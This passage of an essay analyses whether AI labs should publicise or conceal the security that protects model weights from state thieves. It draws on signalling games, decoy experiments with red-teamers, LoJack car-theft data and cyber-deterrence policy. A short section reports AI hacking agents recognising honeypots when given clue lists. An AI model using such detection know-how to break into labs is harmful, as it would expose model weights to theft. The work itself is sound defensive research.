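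Disclosure may also do harm. Robert Verrecchia, another accounting scholar, showed in 1983 that if disclosure has a cost, only firms with good enough news will disclose. Suppose publishing proof raises a thief's true chance of success by 12 points. The lab at 10 moves to 22, which is better than the 30 the attacker would assume if it stayed silent. The lab at 20 moves to 32, which is better than 35. But the lab at 30 would move to 42, which is worse than the 40 the attacker assumes of silent labs, so it keeps quiet and unravelling stops there. *Disclosure, Signaling, and First-Mover (Dis)advantage* (Matsuno, 2024) describes a similar harm in business. A firm that announces its production plans also shows its rival what it knows about demand. It may therefore cut production to make demand look low, and earn less than the rival.

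To deter an attack, a lab must lower the attacker's estimate enough to change its decision. An attacker that goes ahead whenever its estimate is above 17 percent will attack a lab at 22 percent as readily as one at 30. With the 12-point penalty for publishing, none of the five labs can get below 17 percent that way, so none gains by publishing and attackers learn nothing from their silence. If the attacker has time for only one target and will pick the weakest, small differences matter and labs are again under pressure to publish.

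### Spending that points to the weak spot

*Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, Oliveros and Samuelson, 2007) favours openness. In its model, a defender divides resources among several locations without knowing which one the attacker wants most, and the attacker sees the division before choosing a target. Protecting one location more makes an attack elsewhere more likely, so the defender can use protection to steer the attacker. It sometimes leaves a location undefended, or prefers it to be more vulnerable even when better protection would be free. The defender wants its choices to be public because steering works only if the attacker sees them. A lab could similarly guard last year's model less closely to draw thieves away from this year's.

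In Bier and colleagues' model, the defender has no private information about itself, but in Powell's *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), only the defender knows how vulnerable one of its sites is. The defender again moves first, and the attacker sees where it spends money before choosing a target. If the defender spends more on a site because it is weak, it reduces the damage from an attack there but also shows the attacker where to strike.

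Powell found that the answer depends on whether an extra dollar improves a weak site more than a strong one. When weak sites are no easier to improve, the defender pools, meaning it divides its money the same way whether or not a site is weak, so the attacker learns nothing from the spending. The defender may do better to fix a weak site, and accept that this reveals something, when weak sites are easier to improve.

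Suppose that an extra $1 million would cut the chance of a successful attack on an ordinary site from 20 to 10 percent. If spending it on a badly flawed site instead would only cut the chance there from 60 to 55 percent, the move would reveal the flaw for little benefit. If it would cut the chance from 60 to 15 percent, the repair would be worth revealing the flaw. A lab that discovers a hole in its backup system faces this choice when it considers advertising for backup-security engineers. Powell's model assumes that attackers see all spending, but most software repairs are invisible from outside, so a lab can fix some flaws without revealing them. The model fits guards, buildings and job advertisements better.

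### Public odds and a secret schedule

A defender can sometimes reveal how often it guards each target while keeping each day's schedule secret. Stackelberg security games model this situation. They are named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who in 1934 analysed markets in which one firm moves first and the others respond. In the security version, the defender moves first by choosing how often to guard each target, then draws each day's schedule at random. The attacker knows the frequencies, from long observation or an announcement, but doesn't know the schedule for the day.

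In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program of this kind, ARMOR, written by Milind Tambe and colleagues at the University of Southern California. It scheduled checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. The program allowed for several types of attacker because the police didn't know which they faced.

An invented example shows why a defender should publish the odds of a guard being at each site but keep the schedule secret. One dog team guards two terminals, worth 8 and 2 to an attacker. An attack costs 1.8 and fails if the team is at the targeted terminal.

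- If the team spends 80% of its days at the first terminal and 20% at the second, an attack on the first is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 and an attack on the second is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. Both are less than 1.8, so an attacker who knows the odds stays away.
- If the team never leaves the first terminal, the second is worth 2, and the attacker goes there.
- If the attacker doesn't know the odds and guesses that they are even, the first terminal seems to be worth 4. The attacker goes there and meets the dogs four times in five, so the patrol has worked as defence and failed as deterrence.
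- If the attacker has a copy of the schedule, it simply goes wherever the team is not.

The result depends on the assumption that the attacker learns the odds correctly. Somebody planning to attack an airport can sit in a terminal and count patrols for a month, but a hacking team abroad can't watch the inside of a lab. The lab would have to announce its odds, and attackers would have little reason to believe the announcement unless something supported it. Random checks should work better against insiders, because an employee who sees colleagues stopped at the door will learn roughly how often it happens but not whether he will be stopped tonight. The airport example shows only that such a scheme is practical, because an absence of attacks doesn't show whether the patrols deterred anybody.

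### Hiding strength

A strong side can also have a reason to look weak. *Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev 2010) begins with a puzzle about the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950 China wanted to stop American-led forces from occupying North Korea, but it hid its preparations. Schelling had remarked that China chose "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence". Over 300,000 Chinese soldiers moved into the mountains, marching at night, and the American command estimated that it faced no more than about 70,000. The command launched an offensive in late November, and the Chinese army shattered it.

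In Slantchev's model, one side knows whether it is strong or weak and demands a share of some prize. The other side knows only the odds that its opponent is strong. It can accept the demand, go to war unprepared, or prepare and then go to war. The key assumption is that preparing is worthwhile only against a strong opponent. Suppose a strong opponent wins 90% of the time against an unprepared enemy and 65% against a prepared one, while a weak opponent wins 20% and 15%. Suppose also that preparing uses resources worth 10 percentage points in the chance of winning. Preparing lowers a strong opponent's chance of winning by 25 points and a weak one's by 5, so it is worthwhile once the chance of facing a strong opponent exceeds 25%.

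A strong side wants to seem strong while it bargains but weak if war comes, so it sometimes makes the modest demand that a weak side would make. With these numbers, if the enemy initially sees a 40% chance that it faces a strong side, a strong side hides half the time. Slantchev concludes that a missing signal is not safe evidence of weakness. He also found that strong sides hide less often when surprise would hurt the enemy more, because the enemy then prepares as a precaution.

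A foreign service can also respond to a lab's announcement by preparing better. If the lab says it can withstand an ordinary state operation, the service can drop the plan or send its best team. Sending the best team raises the true chance of success from 0.10 to perhaps 0.20, the same harm as in the table, even though the lab has revealed nothing about how its defences work. This is less of a problem when top teams are scarce. By the earlier figures, a top-priority operation costs 15, carries an expected punishment of 2 and uses a team that could earn 40 elsewhere, so the government would need to expect a 57% chance of success to go after weights worth 100.

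The case for labs copying China is weak. A lab that looks poorly defended will catch more intruders and perhaps see some expensive hacking tools. But China could survive losing a battle, whereas a lab can't undo the theft of its weights.

Jensen and colleagues combined formal models with historical cases to ask when a government in a crisis should reveal a secret military capability. Apart from cases where revealing it replaces direct military action, they find two reasons to do so. Revealing a capability can reduce the risk in brinkmanship, where each side lets the danger of war grow until the other gives way, and it can compensate for weakness on the battlefield. In both situations, the governments know they are in a dispute, whereas a state stealing a lab's model weights hopes the lab will never find out. A lab comes closest to such a crisis when it has detected an operation under way.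 If its government reveals that it can see the intruders, they may withdraw, but they will also learn which of their methods no longer work.

### Silence and lies over several rounds

*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) describes a game in which a defender and an attacker meet repeatedly. In each round the defender buys either short-lived protection, such as police patrols, or lasting protection, such as walls. It then announces its choice truthfully, lies about it or says nothing. The attacker may not know how well the patrols work, how much the target is worth or what each measure costs the defender. Zhuang and Bier had earlier found, in a one-round model, that if the attacker knows all of this, the defender should always tell the truth, provided that doing so costs less than lying or saying nothing.

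When the attacker doesn't know how strong a defender is, strong defenders may do better to stay silent. In one example, 90% of defenders are weak and 10% are strong. An attack costs 6 and brings in 20 if it succeeds, which happens one time in three against a weak defender and one time in five against a strong one. Attacks therefore bring in an average of 6.67 against weak defenders and 4 against strong ones, so only weak defenders are worth attacking. Strong defenders stay silent, at a cost of 1, to distinguish themselves from weak ones, but a third of the weak ones do the same. Three-quarters of silent defenders are then weak, so attacking one brings in an average of 0.75 × 6.67 + 0.25 × 4 = 6, exactly the cost of the attack. The attacker attacks silent defenders 85% of the time and always attacks those who speak.

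In this model, silent defenders are slightly more likely to be strong, which is the opposite of unravelling. This happens because a defender can announce which protection it bought but can't prove how well it works, and because secrecy costs more than honesty. The benefit of silence is small, since the attacker still attacks most silent defenders. It also disappears if attacks are much cheaper or more expensive. At a cost of 2 the attacker attacks everybody, and at a cost of 8 it attacks nobody, whatever they announce. The attacker also learns slowly from experience. When attacks cost 2, its belief that a defender is weak rises from 90% to 93% after a successful attack and falls to 88% after a failed one. Zhuang and colleagues admit that secrecy and deception were rare and hard to obtain in their model, although real defenders use both all the time. They suspect this is partly because the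 model's players are perfectly rational.

The same paper contains the best argument for bluffing. Some defenders find patrols expensive, so they build walls and claim to have patrols. With an attack cost of 8, the attacker stays away because it would succeed against patrols only a third of the time. Against the new walls it would have succeeded half the time, for an expected gain of 10. In the next round the attacker learns what the defender built, and the lie stops working. But half the strength of the first walls carries over, and adding it to the second walls is just enough to deter the attacker without lying. If the attacker never finds out, the lie can work in both rounds. A lab could bluff this way to cover the months before a new system is ready.

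The gain from bluffing depends on how many other labs bluff. Suppose that ten labs each claim that thieves would succeed 10% of the time, and attackers know that the real rate at one of them is 50% but not which one. The average is 14%, below the 17% threshold, so this attacker leaves all ten alone. If two of them are bluffing, the average is 18%, and the attacker will go after any of the ten, including the eight that told the truth. A lab's claim deters this attacker only if the attacker is at least 82.5% sure that it is true. Attackers may therefore still target a lab they have caught bluffing, even after it has really improved.

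An intrusion can damage an honest lab's reputation too, because one attack in ten succeeds against a hardened lab even when its claim is true. An attacker that is 90% sure of a lab's claim and then succeeds at its first attempt will lower its confidence to 64% and raise its estimate of success from 14% to 24%, enough to make it try again. Other attackers will learn of the success only if the thief or the victim makes it public, and a government that has stolen a model usually has good reason to keep quiet. The lab may then keep repeating its claim to everyone else for years without knowing that it needs to repair anything.

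## Do attackers behave differently when they suspect defences they cannot see?

Game theorists have to assume how an attacker reacts to a defence it has heard about but can't find. Other researchers have measured the reaction in experiments with professional hackers and in a study of car theft. Both suggest that a hidden defence can change what attackers do once they know it may exist. But the hackers had already agreed to attack, and car thieves have little in common with a foreign intelligence service.

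### Three hackers and a warning

Kimberly Ferguson-Walter leads research on deceptive defences at the US National Security Agency. She began by studying a three-person red team, the kind of group organisations hire to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. The team attacked a live research network four times over about eighteen months, thinking aloud as it worked. She describes the results in *Imposing a Cyber Penalty Against Attackers with Cyber Deception* (2022).

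- On the first visit the team didn't know that 19% of the machines were decoys. It aimed 83% of its exploits (code that uses a flaw to break in) at them. When these failed, the hackers blamed their typing or their tools.
- Before the second visit the researchers told the team about the decoys and how well they had worked. The hackers still couldn't tell which machines were fake. They became more cautious and avoided the old Windows XP machines, which looked easiest to break into.
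- On the third visit the researchers gave the warning but removed the decoys. The team spent much of its time hunting for them, confidently labelled some real machines as fake and never worked out that there were no decoys.
- Before the fourth visit the researchers handed over the decoy system's user guide. The hackers found the decoys harder to identify than they had expected, but they now knew what set off the alarm and avoided it. To do so they had to use slower, older methods.

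The warning did the defender no harm, but the user guide deprived it of its alarm, which fits the case for selective disclosure. The team was also partly deterred on its second visit, when it avoided tempting machines for fear of a trap but stayed in the network. This is thin evidence, however, because the team had only three people, there was no comparison group, and each visit taught the team something it could use on the next.

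### The Tularosa study

The larger experiment that followed was the biggest ever conducted on professional red-teamers, as far as Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues knew when they described it in *The Tularosa study*. Some 139 experts took part. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed 123 of them in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, after dropping two sessions that went wrong and one person who didn't qualify. Participants had worked in cyber security for eight years on average.

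Each participant spent a day alone on a separate copy of a simulated company network with 50 real machines. The instructions told them to act as an advanced hacking group that already had a foothold and wanted to learn about valuable targets without spoiling later operations. For about half the participants, the researchers added 50 decoys that answered scans almost like real machines but could not be broken into. Separately, they told about half the participants that "there may be deception on the network." This produced four groups, and the one with neither decoys nor a warning was the control.

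The researchers set no single goal, so they inferred each person's progress from keystrokes, screen recordings, network traffic and a running chat log. One useful marker was EternalBlue, a well-known exploit for a Windows flaw that they had deliberately left open on several machines. The table combines their figures with alarm counts from Ferguson-Walter's doctoral dissertation, *An Empirical Assessment of the Effectiveness of Deception for Cyber Defense* (2020).

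| Measure | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful exploits reported, average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| EternalBlue attacks detected against real machines, average | 3.87 | 3.82 | 2.90 | 0.87 |
| Participants who copied out valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Alarms from a standard intrusion detector, average | 550 | 734 | 973 | 1,138 |

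The decoys clearly hindered the attackers. Of the commands that named a machine's address, 52% named a decoy, and every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alarm before breaking into a real machine. Six of the 60 participants who faced decoys stole valuable files, compared with 13 of the 63 who faced none, a difference that falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

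The warning seemed to add to the effect of the decoys. The group with both made the fewest EternalBlue attacks and reported more confusion than any other group. A quarter of its members tried to use a stolen administrator account, compared with 53% of the control group. They set off their first decoy alarm after 12 minutes on average, against 21 for people who faced decoys without a warning, apparently because they went looking for the deception. Warned participants in general took 175 minutes to choose their first real target, against 129 for the others, though this difference could be chance (p = 0.07). Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and he or she also mistook several real machines for fakes: "Every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." (A honeypot is a decoy system built to attract intruders.)

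### Did the warning alone change anything?

Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of the warning on people who faced no decoys. Some of these people still blamed defences that did not exist. One wrote that the network was "filled with deception" and that the search had led nowhere for most of the day. In the table, reported successes fall from 8.4 to 4.8 with the warning alone, but the EternalBlue attacks barely change.

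A warning alone may still have an effect. In the control group, 26% of people copied out valuable files, compared with 14% in the group that got only a warning. If those were the true rates, an experiment with groups this small would find a significant difference only about one time in five. The researchers suspect that their simulated network was too tidy. Real networks have many odd failures that a suspicious intruder can blame on a trap, and theirs had few.

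Another possible reason, which matters more for a lab, is that the warning hardly changed what people believed. Ferguson-Walter had raters score participants' end-of-day answers from 1 (certain there was no deception) to 5 (certain there was). People who had faced decoys averaged 3.60, and those who hadn't averaged 2.19. The warning raised the average only from 2.58 to 3.21, a difference that could be due to chance, and the scores covered only about half of the participants. The hackers seem to have judged mostly by what they met on the network. The pilot team took a false warning much more seriously, but by then it had fallen for real decoys and the researchers had told it so. A one-sentence warning from a stranger is almost as easy to give when it is false as when it is true, so a lab that merely announces that it uses decoys may change little until an intruder, or someone the intruder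 trusts, has run into one.

*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) found that red-teamers who believed they were being deceived were more likely to express confusion, self-doubt and frustration. The belief may have caused the frustration, or people who were making no progress may have concluded that somebody was deceiving them.

The evidence that decoys and a warning work best together is weaker than the evidence for decoys alone. The researchers tested many measures but, for lack of space, left out the comparisons that weren't significant, so readers can't tell how many there were. For the stolen account, they give a p-value of 0.0034, but their test statistic implies about 0.034. They also interpret nearly every difference as good for the defender. People who had heard the warning set off more minor decoy alarms, which the researchers count as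 wasted effort, and fewer serious ones, which they count as lack of progress. Fewer serious alarms could also mean that the warning helped people avoid the decoys. Of the 30 people with a warning, 11 tried to log in to a decoy, compared with 22 of the 30 without one. The dissertation acknowledges that this result, taken alone, is consistent with avoidance.

Analyses of the Tularosa data disagree even on the alarm counts. *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025), a simulation study with no new participants, quotes one in which people without a warning set off significantly more decoy alarms of all three kinds counted. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues found the opposite for two of the three kinds.

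### Later tests, with people and with AI agents

Shade, Rogers and colleagues tested a different kind of deception on computer specialists in *The Moonraker Study*. Their software intercepted certain commands on the target machines and returned false answers. Fewer people stole the data, those who did took longer, and participants reported more confusion and surprise. The researchers warned none of the participants, so the study supports the finding that deception slows intruders but doesn't measure the effect of adding a warning.

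Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has run trials of deception tools with 121 organisations, ITPro reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance* reports that about 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise that they use deception. It also reports evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company has honeypots. Even so, they may still carry on with an attack.

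In newer experiments, the attackers are AI agents, language models that plan a break-in and carry it out with hacking tools. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes an agent that recognised freely available honeypots 97% of the time when its instructions listed specific clues and 19% of the time when they didn't. Similarly, on the pilot team's fourth visit, details of how the decoys worked let the hackers get round them. The problem is worse with AI agents because whoever runs them can paste the same list of clues into every one, while human hackers must each learn it.

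Decoys also vary widely in how well they work. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one system, which places fake entry points beside the vulnerable one, reduced the success rate of AI attackers from 95.8% to 79.2%. If attempts were independent, an agent with two tries would succeed 95.7% of the time. Another system, which leads agents into a fake machine, allowed no real break-in on 15 test tasks, even with three attempts at each. Because lures leave the real way in open to any agent that ignores them, *A Gingerbread House* proposes sending every later request from a confirmed attacker to an isolated copy, which doesn't depend on what the attacker believes.

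*Optional Traps* (2026) cautions that few studies compare a network that has decoys with an equally hardened one that has none. Without that comparison, nobody can tell whether the decoys or the ordinary security fixes that came with them stopped the agent.

Some designers now build agents that skip any machine they suspect of being a honeypot. Defenders could therefore protect real servers by making them look like honeypots, but only until attackers learned of the trick.

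### Hidden transmitters in cars

The best evidence that a hidden defence can deter people comes from car theft. LoJack is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, which lets the police track the car after a theft. Nothing outside the car reveals it, so thieves can't avoid the cars that have it, and a buyer's own car is as likely to be stolen as before. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution* (Ayres and Levitt, 1998) uses this fact to interpret changes in total theft. If total theft falls when LoJack arrives, buyers can't have pushed thieves towards their neighbours, so thieves must be stealing less because any car might have a transmitter.

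The two economists could separate this effect from national trends because LoJack reached different places at different times. It started in Massachusetts in 1986, expanded to South Florida in 1988 and three more markets in 1990, and served 12 markets by the end of 1994. A national fall in car theft would also have appeared in places that didn't yet have LoJack. Car theft fell sharply in the central cities that had it, and more modestly in the rest of those states. Rates of other crimes hardly changed, so better policing or a stronger economy is a less likely explanation.

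Car theft fell by 50% in Boston after LoJack arrived, by 35% in Newark and by almost 20% in the Los Angeles area, according to NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*. These are total falls, and other causes may have contributed. LoJack also chose its markets, and if it preferred cities where theft was unusually high, some of the fall might have happened anyway.

A device in a small share of cars can have a large effect because a professional thief steals many cars. If 2% of cars have a transmitter that the police can follow, a thief who steals one car has a 2% chance of taking one of them, while a thief who steals 100 a year has an 87% chance of taking at least one.

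Ayres and Levitt estimated that in high-crime areas an additional LoJack, a tracker hidden in a car, brought society benefits worth fifteen times its cost. The buyer received less than a tenth of those benefits, so too few people bought one. Visible protection, such as a deadbolt or a barbed-wire fence, may help its owner but send the burglar to the house next door. LoJack avoids shifting theft to other cars only as long as thieves don't know which cars have it. If a manufacturer fitted one to every car of a certain model and advertised it, thieves would probably steal other models.

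AI labs face the same division of costs and benefits. A lab that shows off its security may divert a thief to a rival. A hidden alarm that any lab might have could protect them all, but the lab that paid for it would get only part of the benefit. A lab that scatters decoys among its own servers avoids this problem, because an intruder has to be careful with every server and the lab keeps the whole benefit.

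### From car thieves to intelligence services

Repeated attempts help a state that wants a lab's model weights, because it needs to succeed only once. A car thief, by contrast, gains little from each theft, and each one adds to the risk of years in prison.

The thief also has thousands of similar cars to choose from and other ways to make money, while only a handful of labs have the most capable models. In the earlier example of labs that bluff, the attacker was willing to attack any of them once it knew that one in five was poorly defended. Protecting four labs in five would therefore not deter it, even though LoJack deterred thieves with only a small share of cars protected.

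Punishment is the hardest part to transfer from car theft to state hacking. LoJack makes a thief more likely to go to prison, which raises the expected punishment qL in the decision rule, but it doesn't make the car harder to drive away. A state can shield its hackers from foreign courts, so the same rise in q deters it much less.

States do have something to lose, because a hidden alarm that exposes a tool at one lab spoils it for every other target. If the tool is worth 50 to the service, on the scale where the weights are worth 100, and hidden alarms raise the chance of exposure from 10% to 60%, the expected loss rises from 5 to 30. With the earlier costs included, the service now needs a 45% chance of success to go ahead, up from 20%. Hidden alarms are the closest a lab can come to LoJack, but they deter only if the service believes they exist.

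The service may also hold back its best tool and break in with an older one that it is willing to lose. The lab would still face an attack, though a weaker one.

### Slowing an intruder and dissuading one

Participants in the Tularosa study had accepted paid work attacking its network, so they could not pick an easier target or decide that the job wasn't worth doing. The study could therefore measure how far decoys slowed an attacker who had begun, but not whether knowing about them would have stopped anyone from beginning. The researchers suggest that warned attackers may give up sooner, but say this needs more investigation. The LoJack data, by contrast, do reflect people who chose not to steal. The only direct evidence here that hidden defences dissuade anyone therefore comes from car thieves, the attackers least like a state.

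Delay can dissuade an attacker who expects it before starting, because the attacker then takes the extra time into account. Once the operation is under way, the same delay has less effect on the decision, because the attacker has already spent most of the money. In the example with a 17% threshold, the operation cost 5. If 4 of that is spent, the threshold for continuing should fall to 13%. Real people may be more persistent than this rule implies. Tularosa participants who faced decoys without a warning ran up 3,015 failure messages from EternalBlue, nearly three times as many as any other group, apparently because they kept retrying an attack that could never work. Participants who were warned about the decoys ran up 1,098. Keeping decoys secret may therefore waste more of an intruder's time than announcing them.

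Delaying an intruder helps a lab only if someone uses the extra time to catch them. The Tularosa network had no live defenders, and participants faced no consequences for attracting attention. Suppose a lab's monitoring has a 1% chance each day of noticing an intruder who needs 100 days. The intruder would have a 37% chance of staying unnoticed. Tularosa participants who had been warned took 46 minutes, or 36%, longer to choose their first real target. If suspicion lengthened the whole intrusion by 36%, the chance of staying unnoticed would fall to 25%. It is unclear whether a delay measured in a one-day exercise would grow in proportion over months. More than half of the participants said their usual jobs lasted a week or longer, and a state can be more patient than that.

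For deterrence, the most useful thing to know is whether attackers who become suspicious at one target stay suspicious at the next. An intelligence service that has lost a tool to one lab's decoys might then expect decoys at other labs. The Tularosa researchers put their participants on a second, similar network the next day partly to test this. In 2022 Ferguson-Walter wrote that the analysis was still in progress and that the two networks had perhaps been too similar.

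## Have visible cyber defences held governments back?

Economists could measure how hidden transmitters affected car theft because the police count stolen cars. No comparable count of state hacking exists, because attackers conceal their operations and many victims find out years later or never. So researchers studying whether visible defences have restrained governments rely on models, national case studies and the few operations that have come to light. Most of this work also concerns attacks meant to damage a country, and governments may judge those differently from quietly copying a file.

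### Putting the cyber unit on show

Hacking tools are clandestine capabilities of the kind Green and Long describe, so a government can't easily display them. In *Deterrence in the Cyber Realm*, Kostyuk (2021) asked whether a government can deter attacks by displaying its organisations instead. She calls these public cyberinstitutions, meaning efforts that anyone can observe and that signal how well a country can attack and defend. The Belfer Center's *Cyber Securitization*, a summary of an earlier seminar she gave, uses the example of a government that sets up a cyber unit and discloses the unit's estimated budget and staff numbers.

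In her model, a state knows its own strength but its adversary doesn't. She concludes that middle powers, which have few hacking tools, can use such institutions to deter attacks that would seriously damage their economies. But this works only on adversaries that are vulnerable to the costs the institutions create. In the decision rule, a visible cyber unit raises the cost of the operation, c, or the expected punishment, qL. It will do little to deter an attacker if both remain small compared with what the attacker stands to gain.

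Kostyuk also finds that states spend too much on visible defences. Weak states do it to convince strong adversaries that they are strong, and strong states do it to avoid being mistaken for weak ones that are pretending. Both end up with less overall capacity. As an invented example, suppose that deterring an attack is worth 30 to any state, and that each cyber unit costs a strong state 1 and a weak state 3, because the weak state has to train its staff from scratch. If the strong state sets up two units, the weak one can copy it for 6, and the adversary can't tell them apart. Copying ten units would cost the weak state 30, as much as deterrence is worth, so the strong state has to set up eleven to distinguish itself, even if two would do all the useful work.

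A lab that advertises the size of its security team may be less successful at signalling its security, because a poorly defended lab with rich investors can hire just as many people at the same price. Those engineers might have improved security more by repairing flaws that outsiders will never hear about.

Kostyuk uses election interference campaigns to show that her results are plausible. They don't show how often visible institutions deter attackers. Interference also differs from theft because it has to influence the public to succeed, while a thief wants to go unnoticed.

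Estonia, a small state, has made deterrence central to its cyber security policy. It adopted its first national strategy shortly after attacks on its websites and digital services in 2007. Hybrid CoE's *Cyber deterrence*, a 2021 paper from a European centre that studies hybrid threats, credits Estonia with preventing serious harm from global campaigns that badly affected many other countries. But the people behind a global campaign may never have thought about Estonia in particular, so avoiding serious harm is good evidence that its defences work but only weak evidence that they deter attackers.

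*How can small states deter cyberattacks*, a comparison of Estonia and Singapore on the Australian defence website The Forge, uses a more forgiving test. It counts deterrence as successful if adversaries refrain from large, destructive or politically significant attacks and the country quickly contains the rest. A country that regularly lost secrets could still pass. The comparison finds that resilience, the ability to absorb an attack and recover, matters most for both countries. Resilience is little help to a lab whose files are stolen, because the lab can't take back the copies.

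### Fighting hackers on their own servers

Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett, two American strategists, argued in 2017 that deterrence is the wrong strategy for computer networks. *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?* (Lonergan and Montgomery, 2022) summarises their reasoning. Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat that keeps the two sides from fighting, but online, rival states are in "constant contact", with no traditional sovereignty to keep them apart, and they never stop fighting. They conclude that a state should operate continuously against its rivals and take any advantage it can. Fischerkeller expects the rivals to develop a shared understanding of acceptable behaviour over time.

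The two men disagreed with officials who wanted to strengthen deterrence with prosecutions, sanctions and public shaming. They called these weaker forms of punishment and argued that adding more of them doesn't make deterrence stronger. US Cyber Command, the American military's hacking force, adopted much of their approach in 2018.

In *Deterrence by denial in cyberspace* (2023, first published online in 2021), Borghard and Lonergan agree that threats of punishment borrowed from nuclear strategy fit cyberspace poorly. But they think denial can work if defenders do more than secure their own systems. In a conventional war, a defender can deter an invasion by being able to defeat it on the battlefield. Their online equivalent is to attack the other side's hacking tools, servers and organisations, which would lower p, the attacker's chance of success, before the attacker reached its target.

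Stefan Soesanto, a researcher at ETH Zurich, objects that Borghard and Lonergan's proposal is hard to tell apart from the strategy it is supposed to replace. They complain that persistent engagement, Harknett and Fischerkeller's approach, discards deterrence too hastily. Yet they admit that the closest practical example of their own idea is "defend forward", which is itself built on persistent engagement, as Soesanto points out in *Cyber Deterrence Revisited* (2022).

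Publicly known operations have had mixed results. Before the 2018 American elections, Cyber Command sent messages directly to Russian operatives and temporarily disrupted the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda outfit. In 2020 it corrupted the files that controlled Trickbot, a network of hijacked computers. The Internet Research Agency and Trickbot both recovered. Cyber Command's chief told the Senate that it had conducted more than two dozen operations to protect the 2020 elections, and these may well have helped on election day. Soesanto says the public evidence doesn't show whether the operations discouraged anyone from trying again, and that they might have made enemies more determined.

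Lonergan and Montgomery reply that constant offence can't deal with every kind of hostile behaviour, and that deterrence is still possible under the right conditions. They pay particular attention to thresholds, meaning how serious an attack has to be before a threat applies to it. Their view isn't independent, though, because Erica Lonergan published the earlier article as Erica Borghard, and both she and Montgomery held senior posts on the commission that recommended "layered cyber deterrence" to the US government in 2020. A 2021 paper from RUSI, a London defence think tank, warns that using offensive operations to make adversaries hold back involves more than imposing costs, since the operations can also affect what adversaries gain.

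A lab can do little of this itself, because many countries make it illegal for a private company to break into a foreign service's servers. The Stimson Center (2025), an American think tank, gives companies a supporting role in tracing attacks and detecting threats. It sees deterrence as depending mainly on whether governments have the political resolve to act.

### Why the results have disappointed

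Soesanto reviewed six ways that governments might deter hackers and found little evidence for any of them. On denial, he writes that the available data show no correlation between an organisation's security spending and how often intruders breach it. A very secure system may attract the most persistent attackers. However, organisations that expect more attacks also spend more on security, so the missing correlation could hide a real benefit.

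He also doubts that attackers always calculate costs and benefits, as the decision rule assumes. Hacking teams get frustrated, and their plans go wrong. He thinks academics know little about this because the details of operations are secret, so they apply theories from nuclear strategy or criminology to decisions they can't observe.

One of Soesanto's cases bears on hidden alarms, which can deter a state if it fears losing its tools. Between March and June 2019 somebody, perhaps the CIA under a cover name, published the tools, source code and victim list of Oilrig, an Iranian hacking group. The group reused some of its old tools and began producing new ones in July. In May 2020 it became the first known hacking group to use DNS-over-HTTPS, which encrypts a computer's requests for internet addresses, and by July it was hiding commands in images attached to emails. Soesanto thinks the leak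 made life hellish for the Iranian team in the short run but forced it to innovate in the long run. Outsiders don't know whether Oilrig called off any operations in spring 2019, so the case can't show whether losing its tools deterred it for a while.

Signals can also fail because the other side misreads them. In a 2013 American war game, the team playing the United States wanted its hacking to hint at what it could do without seeming aggressive. By then there was a naval blockade, the two sides were exchanging fire, and the enemy had lost 20 aircraft. The scholar Jacquelyn Schneider observed that the opposing team "failed to understand this elegant distinction." In a larger game in 2010, with some 600 players, deterrence failed because it came too late. The enemy had already estimated how the United States and its allies would respond, decided that the benefits were worth it and begun its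 attack. War games are a limited guide to real governments, but the 2010 game suggests that a lab's signal has to arrive before a foreign service has planned and budgeted for its operation.

Britain admitted in its 2022 cyber strategy that its approach did not yet seem to have "fundamentally altered the risk calculus" for attackers. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* (2025) describes growing pressure for more deterrence, partly because some attackers had been getting into networks long before they meant to do damage.

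Some of this pessimism applies less to a lab than to a country. Soesanto says denial works best for states with few computers and little connection to the outside world, such as North Korea, and is out of reach for highly connected ones. A lab has a better chance of defending itself than the United States does, because it has to defend its weights in a few places rather than an enormous number of networks. But Soesanto thinks even a resilient network is unlikely to deter the theft of sensitive data, although it might deter an adversary that has to break into the same network again.

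### What a foreign service can find out for itself

The strongest objection to worrying about public signals is that a capable intelligence service doesn't need them. It can scan a lab's systems, read its job advertisements, recruit an employee and learn from its own failed attacks. It may already know much of what the lab hides from the public. If so, it learns little from a press release, and secrecy mostly keeps information from other labs and customers.

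How far this is true depends on how much the attacker must give up to scout the lab. The attacker in the earlier examples gains 43 by attacking a soft lab, 3 by attacking a hardened one and 10 by going elsewhere. Suppose it can give up 2 to scout the lab and learn for certain which kind it is. After scouting, it would attack only a soft lab.

| How sure it is that the lab is hardened | Gain from attacking at once | Gain from going elsewhere | Gain from scouting first | What it does |
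|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 39 | 10 | 37.7 | Attacks at once |
| 50% | 23 | 10 | 24.5 | Scouts |
| 90% | 7 | 10 | 11.3 | Scouts |
| 95% | 5 | 10 | 9.65 | Stays away |

If this attacker can't scout, it leaves a hardened lab alone only when it is at least 82.5 percent sure the lab is hardened. If it can scout, about 29 percent is enough, because it then finds it worthwhile to check, discovers that the lab is hardened and goes elsewhere. A public signal can therefore help a hardened lab even if it only creates enough doubt to make the attacker scout first. A soft lab gains much less, because its announcement may make the attacker pause to scout, but scouting will reveal the bluff.

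If scouting had no downside, the attacker would always do it, and public signals would make no difference. The downside may be very small for a large state. But scouting is rarely free of risk, because a scout who gets caught can expose a tool or an agent, and a small service may have neither to spare.

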